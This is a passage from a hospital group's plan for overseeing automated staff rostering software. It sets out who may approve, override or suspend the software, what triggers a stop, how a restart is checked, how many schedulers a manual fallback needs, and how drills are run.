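| Monthly roster | Draft it | The ward manager, then a senior clinician |
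| Empty shift more than 48 hours away | Offer it to qualified staff and assign someone who accepts | The ward manager, if nobody accepts |
| Changing someone's published shift more than 48 hours away | Propose a change | The ward manager, with that person's agreement |
| Any change within 48 hours of the shift | Propose a change | The ward manager, or the site manager at night |
| Breaking a rest rule in an emergency | Nothing | The site manager and a senior clinician together |
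| Number of automatic assignments | Up to 100 an hour across the group | The rostering duty lead, after checking why |

The plan takes the double approval of monthly rosters from NHS England and NHS Improvement, which also want hospitals to publish rosters at least six weeks ahead and ideally twelve. Pulse Today reports that trusts, which run NHS hospitals, must give resident doctors (qualified doctors still in training) their detailed rotas six weeks before they begin.

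The figure in the plan's 48-hour limit comes from *Managing rotas and duty rosters for resident doctors in England*, guidance from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union. The BMA says doctors should be prepared to cover an occasional emergency, if able and safe to do so, when the employer has had less than 48 hours' notice. For other changes to a live roster, it prefers employers to ask for volunteers first and to protect leave and training that doctors have already arranged. The guidance covers resident doctors and does not mention software, so applying it to the whole workforce is a choice made in this plan.

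The limit takes up little of managers' time. If the group has 250 wards and departments, and 200 changes a day fall within 48 hours of a shift, each ward or department averages less than one approval a day, so its manager has time to review each change properly.

### Who may override or stop it

| Role | Override | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Member of staff | Decline a late change, except in an emergency they can safely cover | Report a fault to the duty lead at any hour |
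| Ward manager | Change or lock assignments on the ward | Stop automatic assignments for the ward |
| Site manager | Do the same across one hospital | Stop any function at that hospital |
| Rostering duty lead | Reverse a whole run | Stop any function at all six hospitals |
| Guardian of safe working hours | Require a manager to re-examine an assignment | Put a ward on approval for every change |
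| Accountable owner | Reverse any of these decisions | Stop or restart any function |

The software supplier may stop or restart the system only at the duty lead's request.

Suppose a site manager looking for cover at 3 a.m. finds that the software is proposing nurses without intensive-care training for an intensive-care shift. She can reject those proposals, but the same error may be affecting automatic assignments for later in the week, so she suspends automatic assignments at her hospital and calls the rostering duty lead. He finds the same fault at another hospital, suspends the function at all six and marks every assignment since midnight for checking. The person on call for data then looks for the error. Rest and qualification checks keep running, although nobody should trust the qualification check until the records are correct.

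The site manager doesn't have to prove a fault before she acts. If she is wrong, the group records a needless stop but does not discipline her. The duty lead wakes the chief operating officer only if more than 10% of the day's shifts need changing, because the group may then have to postpone operations.

The NHS already has a guardian of safe working hours. Resident doctors file "exception reports" when, for example, they work beyond their scheduled hours. The guardian looks for patterns in these reports and works with departments to change the rota. Under rules that took effect on 4 February 2026, the guardian also sees reports that doctors have withdrawn, according to NHS Employers' *Exception reporting* (2025). Unless the doctor consents, clinical supervisors generally can't see who filed a report. This should make it easier for doctors to report a roster that their own supervisor approved.

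The guardian oversees fines on departments that breach the limits on working hours, and reports to the board every quarter. These powers apply only after a shift has been worked, so the plan adds the power to put a ward on approval. It also extends the role to nurses and other staff. If a group-wide rule caused the breach, the plan charges the fine to the human resources budget, because the ward could not have changed that rule.

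NHS England and NHS Improvement recommend that boards see a monthly figure for the share of shifts filled by automatic rostering. The group reports this figure with the number of overrides and the reasons for them, to avoid turning it into a target.

### When to suspend and when to restart

A right to stop the system is more useful if people know when to exercise it. The Secure Controls Framework's *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies* (2026), part of a catalogue of security controls, calls for organisations to define the criteria for deactivating a system and the people responsible. According to EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, NIST's suggested actions also cover stopping individual components, so the plan can provide for stopping one function while keeping the others.

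| Trigger | Who or what acts | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| A separate check finds an assignment that breaks a rest rule | Software, at once | The function that made it |
| More than 100 automatic assignments in an hour | Software, at once | Automatic assignments |
| Staff records more than two hours out of date | Software, after a second check | Automatic assignments and proposals |
| The newest change would wait over an hour | Duty lead | Optional changes, such as swaps |
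| Ten similar exception reports from one ward in a week | Guardian | Changes without approval on that ward |
| A manager on duty suspects a serious fault | That manager | Any function within the manager's authority |

Software acts first in some rows because a fault can spread before anyone notices it. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that AI agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. They were discussing AI incidents in general, but a solver that makes hundreds of assignments an hour raises the same problem.

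Restarting the system requires more people than stopping it. The head of rostering must identify the cause and test the correction on a copy of the roster. The head of workforce information confirms that the records are right and include every change staff made by hand, because the solver may undo any that are missing. The system then makes proposals for one day without carrying them out, and staff check them. After that, the chief operating officer or a named deputy approves the restart.

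One day without errors is weak evidence that the system is reliable. If 1.2% of its proposals are wrong, or about three a day, there is still a 5% chance that a day's 250 proposals contain no errors, assuming errors are independent. Over three days, or 750 proposals, there is the same 5% chance of seeing no errors if 0.4% are wrong, or about one a day. Under the plan, automatic assignments therefore restart at one hospital after the first error-free day and at the others after the third.

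### Staffing the fallback

During a suspension, the last published roster stays in force and schedulers change it by hand. Suppose 5% of the 5,000 shifts need changing on an ordinary day, for example because someone is ill. At six minutes each, those 250 changes would take 25 hours and require four schedulers on seven-hour shifts.

If $r$ is the share of shifts that need changing and $m$ the minutes per change, the number of schedulers, rounded up, is

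$$N = \left\lceil \frac{5000\,r\,m}{60 \times 7} \right\rceil.$$

| Shifts that need changing | Changes | Schedulers at 6 minutes each | Schedulers at 9 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 500 | 8 | 11 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 15 | 22 |

At 20%, the right-hand column is probably more accurate. During a flu outbreak, the colleagues who usually agree to an extra shift are ill or already working, so schedulers have to make more calls for each change.

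The group also needs more schedulers during the morning rush than the daily total suggests. If four schedulers spread their shifts evenly over 24 hours, there is usually only one on duty. Suppose 100 of the 250 changes arrive between 05:00 and 07:00, when people call in sick. Those changes take ten hours of work, so the group needs five schedulers at once to finish by 07:00. At 20%, with the same arrival pattern, it needs 20 schedulers.

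A hospital group is unlikely to keep 20 spare schedulers for a bad morning, but ward managers can fill some gaps from their own teams. If they handle 600 of the 1,000 changes at six minutes each, the work takes about 15 minutes per ward across the 250 wards. The other 400 changes need six central schedulers over the day. Handling changes takes ward managers away from patients. Two managers may also call the same temporary nurse, so all requests for staff from outside the ward go through the central desk.

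If changes still arrive faster than people can process them, more calls will only lengthen the backlog, as Southwest found. The chief operating officer then has to postpone planned operations so that there are fewer shifts to fill. Emergency departments and intensive care still get staff first.

The published roster also runs out eventually. If the group publishes four-week rosters six weeks before they start, staff always have at least six weeks of shifts to work from, but a suspension that begins the day before publication will make the next roster late almost immediately. The plan therefore keeps monthly planning running during a suspension unless the fault affects it too.

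### The cost of needless stops

Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that a trigger stops the system when nothing is wrong. That makes an average of $365 \times 0.01 = 3.65$ needless stops a year. If each lasts a day and needs 25 hours of manual work, the total is about 91 hours a year. That is manageable for a group of this size, provided that trained people are available on the day.

Adding triggers increases the number of needless stops. With five independent triggers, each with a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, the group can expect about 18 needless stops a year. If it also has two real faults a year, nine stops in ten will be needless, and staff will begin to restart the system without looking for a cause.

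A second check can reduce false alarms, but it can also miss a real fault. In the single-trigger example, if the second check wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms and overlooks 10% of the real faults, needless stops fall from 3.65 a year to about one every three years, but the group misses one real fault every five years. The check therefore prevents 3.3 needless stops a year but misses 0.2 real faults, so it is worthwhile only if a missed fault does less harm than about 16 needless stops.

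The group accepts a delay in dealing with out-of-date staff records, because ward managers still check late changes. It does not accept a delay in dealing with a broken rest rule, because an exhausted nurse could be left giving medicines.

### Drills

The six minutes per change is a guess that a drill can check. If changes take nine minutes, the group needs six schedulers on an ordinary day instead of four. A drill can also show that a site manager's account has lost its permission to suspend the system, or that half the numbers on the contact list are wrong. It is better to find these problems in a drill than during a real failure, which is when London's ambulance service learned that nobody had tested its fallback for the loss of a server.

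The group can start drills at one hospital. It has about 833 shifts a day, so if 5% of them change, staff have 42 changes to make, which takes just over four hours of work. Staff there suspend automatic assignments for a day, time each change and then complete the full restart. For the 20% case they use a copy of the roster, because creating 1,000 real gaps for practice would be irresponsible. At least one drill should begin at 3 a.m. without warning, to test who answers the phone at night.

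Schedulers and managers need a fallback procedure and practice using it. If 40 of them might have to run it and four take part in each drill, the group needs ten drills a year for everyone to practise once. Unnecessary suspensions of automated scheduling can replace some drills if staff time the work and record what went wrong.

The NHS already runs a small test of this kind. Under the new rules, every resident doctor must send a test exception report, and the guardian can compare the list of eligible doctors with the list of those who have access to the reporting system. If a doctor reports an access problem and the hospital doesn't fix it within seven days, the guardian investigates and can impose a fine. NHS England (2026) requires hospitals to spend these fines on trainees' education, training and working environment. The hospital group applies the same deadline to its stop controls.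 If a site manager can't suspend the system during a drill, they must have working access within seven days, and the duty lead covers that hospital until then.
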